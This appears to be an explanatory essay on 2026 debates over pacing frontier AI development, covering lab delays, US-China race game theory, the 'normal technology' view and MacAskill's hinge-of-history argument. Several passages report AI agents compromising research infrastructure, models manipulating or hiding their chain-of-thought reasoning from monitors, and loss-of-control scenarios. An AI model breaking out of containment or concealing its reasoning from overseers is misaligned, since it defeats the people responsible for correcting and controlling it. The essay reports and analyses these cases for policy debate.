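| No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds unless safety keeps up | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, put off full internal use of one model, and paused the general release of new frontier models |

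The METR arrangement comes closest to what Amodei wants from the rest of the industry. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had that access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier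 Claude model pretraining to January*). It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

These drawbacks are real but small. Research continued during the delay, which Lifland estimates will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Investors clearly did not panic, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

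The 14-day wait drew the most scorn. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 when the driver needed to stop. After reading Amodei's new essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei calls the wait a "first small step" and says that Anthropic may lengthen it. But it is less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends for everyone, which suggests that one company will slow down only a little while its competitors promise nothing similar.

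### What OpenAI's chief scientist would withhold

Jakub Pachocki reached a similar position at OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published on 6 September 2026, he warned that no company could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Scaling a model means training it with more computing power, which he regards as the main source of progress in AI.

Today's models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI monitors this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable because models increasingly mix their private reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at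 solving problems without writing it down. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can advance.

He writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he gives no threshold or date. For the industry as a whole, he wants safety bars that every developer must meet before continuing, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until those exist, he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

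OpenAI had already slowed part of its work that summer, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks. In August it moved its Astra models into more secure environments because of their possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Limiting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall, and evaluators would have to track all of its computing power to know whether it had slowed down.

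Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and other people's models will be dangerous whatever OpenAI does. Defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents and invent new protections, perhaps including some against engineered pathogens. He warns against using this as "an excuse for recklessness". The argument supports using the best existing models to fix security holes now more strongly than it supports training the next generation. A defensive model is useful only if its makers can trust it, and Pachocki says they are losing their best way of checking whether they can.

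He also points out that progress on alignment has usually been tied to progress in general. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers advanced alignment and also made the first AI assistants possible. This overlap is a practical problem for Amodei's waiting period. Anthropic has promised not to use a new model for *capabilities* research for 14 days, but it can still use the model for alignment research, and some of what it learns will probably improve the next model.

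### The charge that they lead the race they warn about

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's *AISN #86*.

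The facts behind the charge are largely undisputed. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He published his warning three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra.

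Neither man is necessarily inconsistent. A government can favour a disarmament treaty and still keep its missiles until the other side signs, and Pachocki says openly that he does not think speeding up is the right *collective* choice. The more damaging accusation is that the companies speed up the race by taking part in it. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

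His reply is what he calls the "race to the top". By this he means that a successful company can show that responsible practices are possible, and that competition for staff, customers and good publicity will push others to copy them. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This works best if Anthropic leads, because talented people want to work there, but he admits that it works to some extent even if Anthropic is behind.

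Mowshowitz argues from that admission that a company has less need to be first if it can get others to improve their safety practices from second place. He also thinks that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are still inadequate.

Embedded evaluators are the best available test of the race-to-the-top theory. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, and in mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four outside assessors. This looks like a race to the top, though OpenAI may have been responding more to the White House than to Anthropic. Between the two announcements, the White House had asked the whole industry for similar steps in a set of voluntary commitments called the Accord on Super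 Intelligence. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by the pseudonymous critic CA23, calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed" but allows that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The waiting period will be a harder test because it slows a company down. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopts one in 2027 without a legal requirement, Amodei's theory will look considerably better. It will look worse if neither does, and worse still if Anthropic drops its own waiting period when a competitor gets close, as it dropped its promise to pause. Even if other companies adopt one, that would not settle whether Anthropic has made the world safer overall, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without it.

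### What is left to decide, and when

On this view, society has to decide repeatedly how fast AI development should go, rather than choosing once whether to continue or stop. Congress decides whether to pass a law. An agency then decides how long the waiting period should be and whether a particular model is too dangerous to train or release. The US government also has to decide what it would accept in an agreement with China.

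Amodei's forecasts make the first of these decisions urgent. In his September essay, he fears that a misaligned swarm could take over the internet in six to twelve months, which would be between March and September 2027. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. A waiting period would have to be in force before any company had such a researcher, because afterwards much of the acceleration it was meant to limit could already have happened.

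Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass one in the next few years, perhaps against White House resistance. That is too late for Amodei's timetable. The first decision with a set date comes in January, when Anthropic must judge whether its safety work is good enough to begin training its next model, and no law yet gives anyone else a say in that decision.

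## The case for continuing without delay

People can support full-speed AI development without believing that it is safe. Many supporters accept that superintelligence could decide the course of history, and some want to hurry for that reason. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expressed this view on 8 September 2026, two days after Pachocki published his warning. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Curi and colleagues. If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters".

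Bessent's argument is about rivalry. Other people would continue even if the US had no rival, because they think a delay would lead to more deaths, or that a pause would drive away the investors whose money makes progress possible.

### What the leader is supposed to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the rivalry argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake in the race to build it. Lawfare reported at the time that he expected AGI as soon as 2027 and was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis. He stood to gain if others believed it, though he may well have been investing because he believed it himself.

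Bessent said that if China overtook the US in AI, even a $1.5 trillion defence budget would no longer matter, according to 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026). Ordinary technological leads don't have that effect, because a country with worse aircraft can still threaten its enemies with nuclear missiles. An AI lead would be decisive only if it also neutralised those missiles, perhaps by finding hidden submarines or running a missile defence that lets nothing through. Analysts disagree about whether AI could do this, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would give even a superintelligence trouble, and others expect any advantage to be short-lived because spies would steal the technology.

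Aschenbrenner argues that moving fast now would let the US be more cautious later. With a healthy lead, he wrote, the US could "cash in" part of it at the critical moment and spend the time on alignment. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Bessent made a similar point in June 2026, when he told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to discuss AI only because the US was ahead (reported in 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026)).

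A larger lead allows more caution. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the US stopped alone. Even if the US used its whole lead for safety work, it would have less time than the one or two years Amodei hopes for or the many years Lifland thinks the work needs.

### The race as a game

Suppose the US and China each choose once between racing and slowing down, without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative values are 4 for winning alone, 3 for a joint slowdown, 2 for a close race, and 1 for losing to a rival that never slowed. In each cell below, the first number is the value to the US and the second is the value to China.

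| | China slows | China races |
|--|--|--|
| US slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, the US gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, the US gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In his remark, Bessent assumes the right-hand column, where China won't pause, and concludes that the US shouldn't either.

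The table leaves out the possibility that people lose control of AI. Let *p* be the chance of this if at least one country races, and score that outcome as 0 for both. When China slows, racing is worth 4(1 − *p*) to the US, which is less than 3 once *p* is above 25%. When China races, the US still does better by racing, because 2(1 − *p*) is always more than 1 − *p*. Above 25%, then, each country wants to slow down if it is confident that the other will, and to race if it isn't. Neither is tempted to cheat any longer, but they lack a way to be sure about each other.

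The 25% threshold comes from scoring loss of control at 0, one point worse than losing to a rival. If loss of control scores −*L* instead, racing against a country that has slowed down is the better choice only when *p* is below 1/(4 + *L*). At a score of −6 the threshold is 10%, and at −96 it is 1%. The worse someone thinks extinction is compared with defeat by China, the less risk they will accept in order to win.

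If the US joins the race, it may also increase the risk of losing control of AI. Take the score of −6 and suppose that China, racing alone, has a 10% chance of losing control. If US participation raised the chance of losing control above about 21%, the US would do better to slow down even if China kept racing. So the argument that China won't pause does not by itself settle whether the US should race, although the risk would have to rise a lot to outweigh that argument.

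Real countries and companies can also choose more than once. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. A government that tried the same thing would risk a few months of its lead instead of the whole race. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

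### A brake on whoever is behind

A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026; roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's 'AI brake' talk frighten us"), attacked Pachocki's essay on 9 September, the day after Bessent spoke. The commentary calls a slowdown an "asymmetric brake" because the chaser would never catch up with the leader. It argues that international coordination would become a barrier to entry, outside audits would give somebody the power to certify, and compulsory safety standards would be controlled by whoever writes them. As a precedent, it cites semiconductors, where it says export controls and licences for chipmaking machines turned a technical lead into a legal one.

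The objection that slowing down would let rivals catch up applies to some proposals more than others. A ban on training runs above a certain size would roughly preserve the leader's advantage if existing models stayed in use. A limit on what any model may do would let a country that was behind catch up to that limit. Amodei's waiting period would hold back only the leader if only American companies observed it.

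This is one opinion piece, not a statement of Chinese policy, but it gives Bessent some support. The author advises China to keep its own pace and to treat American opposition to data centres as a temporary opportunity. If officials in Beijing think the same way, they would see a voluntary American pause as either a trick or an opportunity. The author also argues that China should do safety work more thoroughly than others, treating it as a capability rather than a constraint, and should prefer open models that many parties can verify.

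### Why a race could be worse than losing one

Rendall and colleagues make the main case against racing. They take seriously the idea that superintelligence could let one state dominate the others, but argue that racing to build it first would endanger everyone, because a rival might pull ahead, the competition might start a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether.

A country that slows down is easier to overtake, so the possibility of being overtaken is a weak reason to slow down. It is a stronger reason if racing itself creates the rival. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the US constructed and promoted almost all of the story about a Chinese bid for dominance. Washington has not consistently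 acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But if American leaders keep announcing a race, China may feel compelled to join it.

That is a good reason to doubt that China is developing AI as fast as it can, but Bessent claimed only that China wouldn't pause. If an American company paused, a Chinese company six months behind could overtake it by continuing at its usual pace.

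War could start in several ways. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might hand launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments could each expect to win. A government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge doubts about this last route, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over apparently harmless research. Still, the US accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. That is also when Aschenbrenner wants the leading country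 to slow down and work on alignment, so his plan would have the US pause when its rival had most reason to attack.

Losing control is the one danger with no close precedent in earlier arms races. Racing leaves less time for alignment, diverts people and money from it, and makes governments more secretive and less willing to share safety research. It also gives the least careful competitor the most influence over the outcome. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

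Aschenbrenner also worries about misaligned AI, which is partly why he wants the US to have a lead. He and his critics disagree about what the leading country would do with that lead. His plan works only if the US can reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, if it can then persuade or force China to accept its terms, and if its government wants to use the lead to work on safety. There is already some evidence on the third condition. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), when Trump and Xi agreed in September on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He was treating the lead as a reason to avoid the caution it was supposed to allow. A later president might behave differently, and the administration has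 since obtained voluntary safety commitments from the industry.

They also differ in their assumptions about how large the risk from AI itself is. The argument for staying ahead is strong if alignment is fairly easy, since the third danger then shrinks, but if alignment is hard, an American victory could be as fatal as a Chinese one. None of this is a case for a halt. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that governments could verify one, and suggest that steering development towards defensive uses and sharing AI safety research may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do.

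### What a delay costs the living

The remaining arguments would apply even if there were only one AI company. Rendall and his co-authors quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI will probably compress a hundred years of technological progress into ten unless people agree to hold it back. If medicine advanced at that pace, people now in middle age could live to see cures that would otherwise arrive after their grandchildren had died. About 60 million people die every year, most of them from disease. Even if AI saved only some of them at first, delaying a cure by a year would mean losing everyone it would have saved in that year.

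In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) calls never developing superintelligence worse than "even a moderate existential risk". The essay reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying "if no one builds it, everyone dies."

One reply is that cures don't require superintelligence. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, argues in *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026) that specialised systems such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars can save lives without dangerous general abilities, and that society has barely begun to use the models it has. This is convincing for problems already reduced to a narrow task, such as predicting a protein's shape, but less so for ageing or Alzheimer's disease, where researchers don't yet know what the task is. It is also uncertain how much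 a general system would speed up cures, because new treatments would still have to be tested in trials and manufactured.

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Humanity was hitting a wall before AI came* (2026) that a world without advanced AI would not stay as it is. He begins in Shimokitazawa, a Tokyo neighbourhood famous for its youth culture, where in 2023 he found crowds of grey-haired people. He writes that humanity "had to roll the dice one more time". But because populations age over decades, this decline is a reason not to refuse superintelligence forever, and has little bearing on whether to spend five more years making it safe.

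### Whether the chance would come back

A delay would be much worse if it became permanent, and wolajacy thinks it probably would. In an essay, wolajacy attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, and to growing investment, which depends on debt prices and the mood of the markets. Progress looks exponential, wolajacy argues, only because spending keeps rising. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave and be hard to win back. Wolajacy therefore concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a period in which funding for the field collapses.

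The figures support part of this. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. Moore's law alone would give about 1.4-fold, so more than half of the doublings come from elsewhere, mainly from people buying more chips. Xinhua reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to November 2026. If spending stopped growing, a tenfold increase in computing power would take between six and seven years instead of two and a half.

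That would slow the field without ending it. If investors lost confidence and spending on chips fell permanently by half, Moore's law would bring the computing power sold each year back to its old level in two years at the usual rate, or in four if chips doubled in power only every four years. The essay's two forces also leave out better training methods. If these keep cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, they and Moore's law would together give about a fourfold yearly gain with no growth in spending, compared with about sevenfold now. The gain would be smaller in practice, because investment also funds the experiments that lead to better methods.

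A pause on training also wouldn't remove every reason to buy chips. Under Hendrycks's proposal, companies could keep selling access to their existing models, which need chips to run. Investors who were counting on superintelligence would still lose money, perhaps a lot. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but it recovered both times. Neural networks, which many researchers had given up on, became the basis of today's systems.

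Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, finds the fear of never restarting hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She writes that if superintelligence is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. Her argument answers the worry about investors well, since investors return when they expect a profit.

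It works less well against a ban that governments never lift. Many countries have prohibited human cloning for decades and show little sign of lifting their bans. Few people feel they are missing much without cloning, but many would want a cure for ageing, so the greater the benefits of superintelligence, the harder a permanent ban would be to keep. The rules for ending a halt could still let one government prolong it, as the vetoes in MIRI's draft treaty would.

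## The case that there is no single moment of decision

People who argue for stopping, pacing or hurrying AI development all treat the next few years as decisive. There are two independent reasons to doubt this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful technologies change society slowly and in many places, so no single choice settles the outcome. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that in a history that could last a billion years, the most influential people ever are very unlikely to be alive today.

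### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new technology passes through four stages and something limits the speed of each.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
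|--|--|--|
| Invention | Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model | The cost of computing, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the method into products | Products have to meet real-world failures before developers can fix them |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | People have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong |
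| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but that took more than two decades because developers could not put thousands of cars that drove badly on public roads to learn. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how such delays can arise because developers have to wait for data and because people may not want to be test subjects.

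Hospitals have good reason to be slow too. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Even a technology that works may need a reorganised workplace before it brings much benefit. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first generating station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

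If AI spreads like this, people will make thousands of decisions about it. A hospital chooses whether to trust a diagnostic system, a regulator decides what evidence to demand, and both can change their minds after a bad result. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea of a critical point after which humanity can't stay in control. They also think people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, because a system's effects depend heavily on the setting it is used in. If they are right, a promise to stop just before AGI would be unworkable, because nobody would know when to stop.

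Slow adoption would not help much if a single system could seize power on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. Society can limit a system's power by giving it access only to what it needs, auditing it, and installing automatic cut-offs like those stock exchanges use. They think these controls need no scientific breakthrough and can work even if alignment is imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get around any such limits.

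### Whether the AI of 2026 fits

The economic half of the argument has held up fairly well. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that even the journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects their views on safety, saw average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and pay in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In November the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, still called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". By then the labour market looked less reassuring. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* reported that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, with AI as a possible cause.

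Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's abilities have held up less well. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that events have already disproved these predictions or soon will. The predictions are hard to test because the trained people may use simple automated tools. In a September 2025 reply to critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor added that better AI often improves people's performance too.

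In the same reply, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They also thought it would not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Fourteen months later, AI was still far from doing the research alone, but METR had found that it nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, so "nowhere close" no longer seems right. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the original essay, expected a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and disputed that advanced AI would spread slowly.

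The four-stage argument also applies least to AI research. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to use its own model, has no cautious customers to win over, and can often test new code by running it. So AI could change the laboratories that build it long before it changes hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better model would still face barriers to adoption in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in summary that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face challenges this claim, because it happened during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI failed to contain its models, and that better containment is the kind of control they recommend. But at least some safety decisions evidently have to come before a product reaches the public.

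Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals don't have to wait for slow organisational change before misusing AI. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict what companies release, and would spread defences widely so that safety does not depend on a single barrier. They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. They also warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures, so even this gradual view sets something like a deadline for that investment.

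Their original essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so it does not answer Bessent's fear of falling behind China. They also say they do not know what will happen after AI becomes far more advanced than it was in 2025.

Someone can expect society to make many decisions about AI, rather than a single one, without believing that AI is a normal technology. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 458* that nobody can treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. But he also writes that people will have to make "many decisions" about how to shape AI, use it and distribute its benefits.

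### A turning point for institutions

*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) calls AI a critical juncture, a short period in which choices are unusually likely to have lasting effects. The paper takes the idea from *Why Nations Fail* by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who use the Black Death as an example. The plague killed 30 to 50% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and the shortage of workers pushed wages up. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to cap wages, and serfdom grew stronger there, while lords in Western Europe did not, and feudalism weakened. These different responses to a plague nobody chose affected who had power for centuries.

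Nagar and Eaves expect AI to magnify differences between countries in a similar way. The US and China hold more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, while 2.2 billion people still have no internet access. One government might be building an agency to oversee superhuman AI while another is still laying internet cables. The gap would be widest if AI advanced quickly and stayed in a few countries. If it advanced slowly and spread widely, governments would have time to copy what worked elsewhere.

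When a government does nothing, its existing laws set policy by default. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of American social media platforms, which removed faked images when victims reported them as copyright violations but left them up when victims reported them as privacy violations. This happened because copyright law covered the first kind of complaint and no comparable law covered the second, not because anyone had decided that copyright mattered more than a victim's privacy.

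Nagar and Eaves write mainly about how institutions adapt, but institutions also largely determine who shares in the gains. A country could decide to proceed with AI and still have to settle who owns the systems, what officials may do with them and how to tax the income. Those choices could matter as much to most of its citizens as when a company trains its next model.

The comparison with the plague is limited, because medieval Europeans could not have chosen to prevent the Black Death, whereas a small number of companies are building advanced AI deliberately and might be stopped. Institutions can also share out AI's benefits only if people remain in control of it. The institutional argument is therefore a good reason to consider more than whether to proceed, but not a reason to skip that question.

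### What MacAskill means by influence

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) examines the stronger claim that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live.

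He measures a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of resources directly at that time instead of investing them. This depends on what the person knows, so a prehistoric hunter who could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it would have lived at a *pivotal* time but not an influential one.

MacAskill chose this definition to help donors who care about the distant future decide when to spend their money. At a 5% return, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. A donor therefore needs a special reason to spend it today, such as living at the most influential time in history.

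### One century in a million

MacAskill made a rough calculation in an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, until about the time the last stars form, that alone gives it an expected future of 100 million years, or one million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a one-in-a-million chance.

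This is a *prior*, a probability assigned before looking at the evidence. The strength of the evidence is its *Bayes factor*, how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. Odds of one to a million need a factor of about a million to become even.

A Bayes factor of a million is far above the 100 that counts as "decisive" evidence. According to MacAskill, a clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a factor of about 3, so it would take thirteen independent trials, all pointing the same way, to reach a million. He thought the case for a hinge of history rested on informal arguments that deserved far less weight than that much evidence would.

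He also estimated the factor more directly. If people lived at the hinge of history, they would certainly see signs of it. But people at other times would sometimes see such signs too, for example during the Reformation or the world wars. If this happened in only one of the past hundred centuries, the factor would be at most 100, and a chance of one in a million would rise to at most one in ten thousand.

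MacAskill calls the claim that we live at the most important moment ever "fishy" as well as unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet nobody is suspicious when a random-looking order appears. If the cards come out in perfect sequence, the obvious explanation is that nobody shuffled the deck. Someone who concludes that they live at the most important moment should likewise suspect their own reasoning. More than two thousand years ago, Li Si, an adviser in the Chinese state of Qin, made a similar claim when he urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

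### A prior that favours early centuries

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, replied under MacAskill's 2019 post that its conclusion depended mostly on its prior, and that the prior was wrong. Some events, such as human extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once. If one happens early, it can't happen later, so the prior should give early centuries more weight than late ones.

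Ord illustrated this with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance, anywhere from 0 to 1, of happening in every century. After *n* centuries without the event, Laplace's rule puts the chance for the next century at 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers to count people instead of centuries, since more people means more chances for something decisive to happen. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the figure to about 1 in 20. A variant of the rule that Ord prefers gives about 1 in 40.

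The same evidence leads to very different conclusions from these starting points:

| Assumption | Prior for this century | Bayes factor needed for even odds | Chance after evidence with a factor of 100 |
|--|--|--|--|
| A million centuries, all equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | About 2,000 | 5% |
| Laplace's rule, counting people | 1 in 20 | 19 | 84% |

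MacAskill pointed out that Ord was using Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of a decisive event this century, whereas MacAskill was asking whether people now have more influence than people at any other time. A catastrophe that nobody could prevent would be a decisive event, but it wouldn't give anyone influence.

He also showed that the rule fails when applied to his own question. If there will only ever be three people, the first gives herself a 1/2 chance of being the most influential. If she isn't, the second gets 1/3, and if neither is, the third gets 1/4. The overall chance that one of the three is the most influential is then only 3/4, although one of them must be. The answer also depends on where the count starts, and is much higher if the count starts with the Industrial Revolution than with the first humans.

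Ord replied that he would use the rule only where an event rules out later ones, not for something like the strongest person ever. He thought MacAskill's prior was too strong, since it implied almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century, even after considering the evidence. Another commenter applied the equal-chances assumption to the past, where it would have made a trip to the Moon in humanity's first million years very unlikely.

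By the end of the exchange, Ord and MacAskill agreed that earlier people should get more weight, but not on how much more. Ord conceded that, given this, neither his conclusion nor MacAskill's followed from the prior alone. This seems right, because a reasonable change in the starting assumption moves the answer from 0.01% to 84%, so people can't use the calculation to decide how worried to be about AI. After allowing for some unusual features of the present, MacAskill put his own estimate between 0.1% and 1%, which he called "very made-up and very unstable".

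### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a mistake in the calculation behind the one-in-a-million figure. MacAskill had averaged the possible lengths of the future and divided one by the result. He should have worked out the chance for each possible length and averaged those chances. Suppose humanity is equally likely to last ten more centuries or two million. The average is about a million centuries, so MacAskill's method gives a chance of about one in a million. But there is a 50% chance that only ten centuries remain, and in that case this century has a 1 in 10 chance of being the most influential. The correct figure is therefore about 5%.

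MacAskill corrected the post in 2020 by restricting the claim to cases where the future really is enormous. Mogensen thinks this changes the subject, because Parfit called the present dangerous on the grounds that humanity might not survive it. Under MacAskill's version, anyone who knew they lived at the hinge of history would also know that humanity would survive for a very long time, and so would have no reason to worry about extinction.

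### Whether later people will know more

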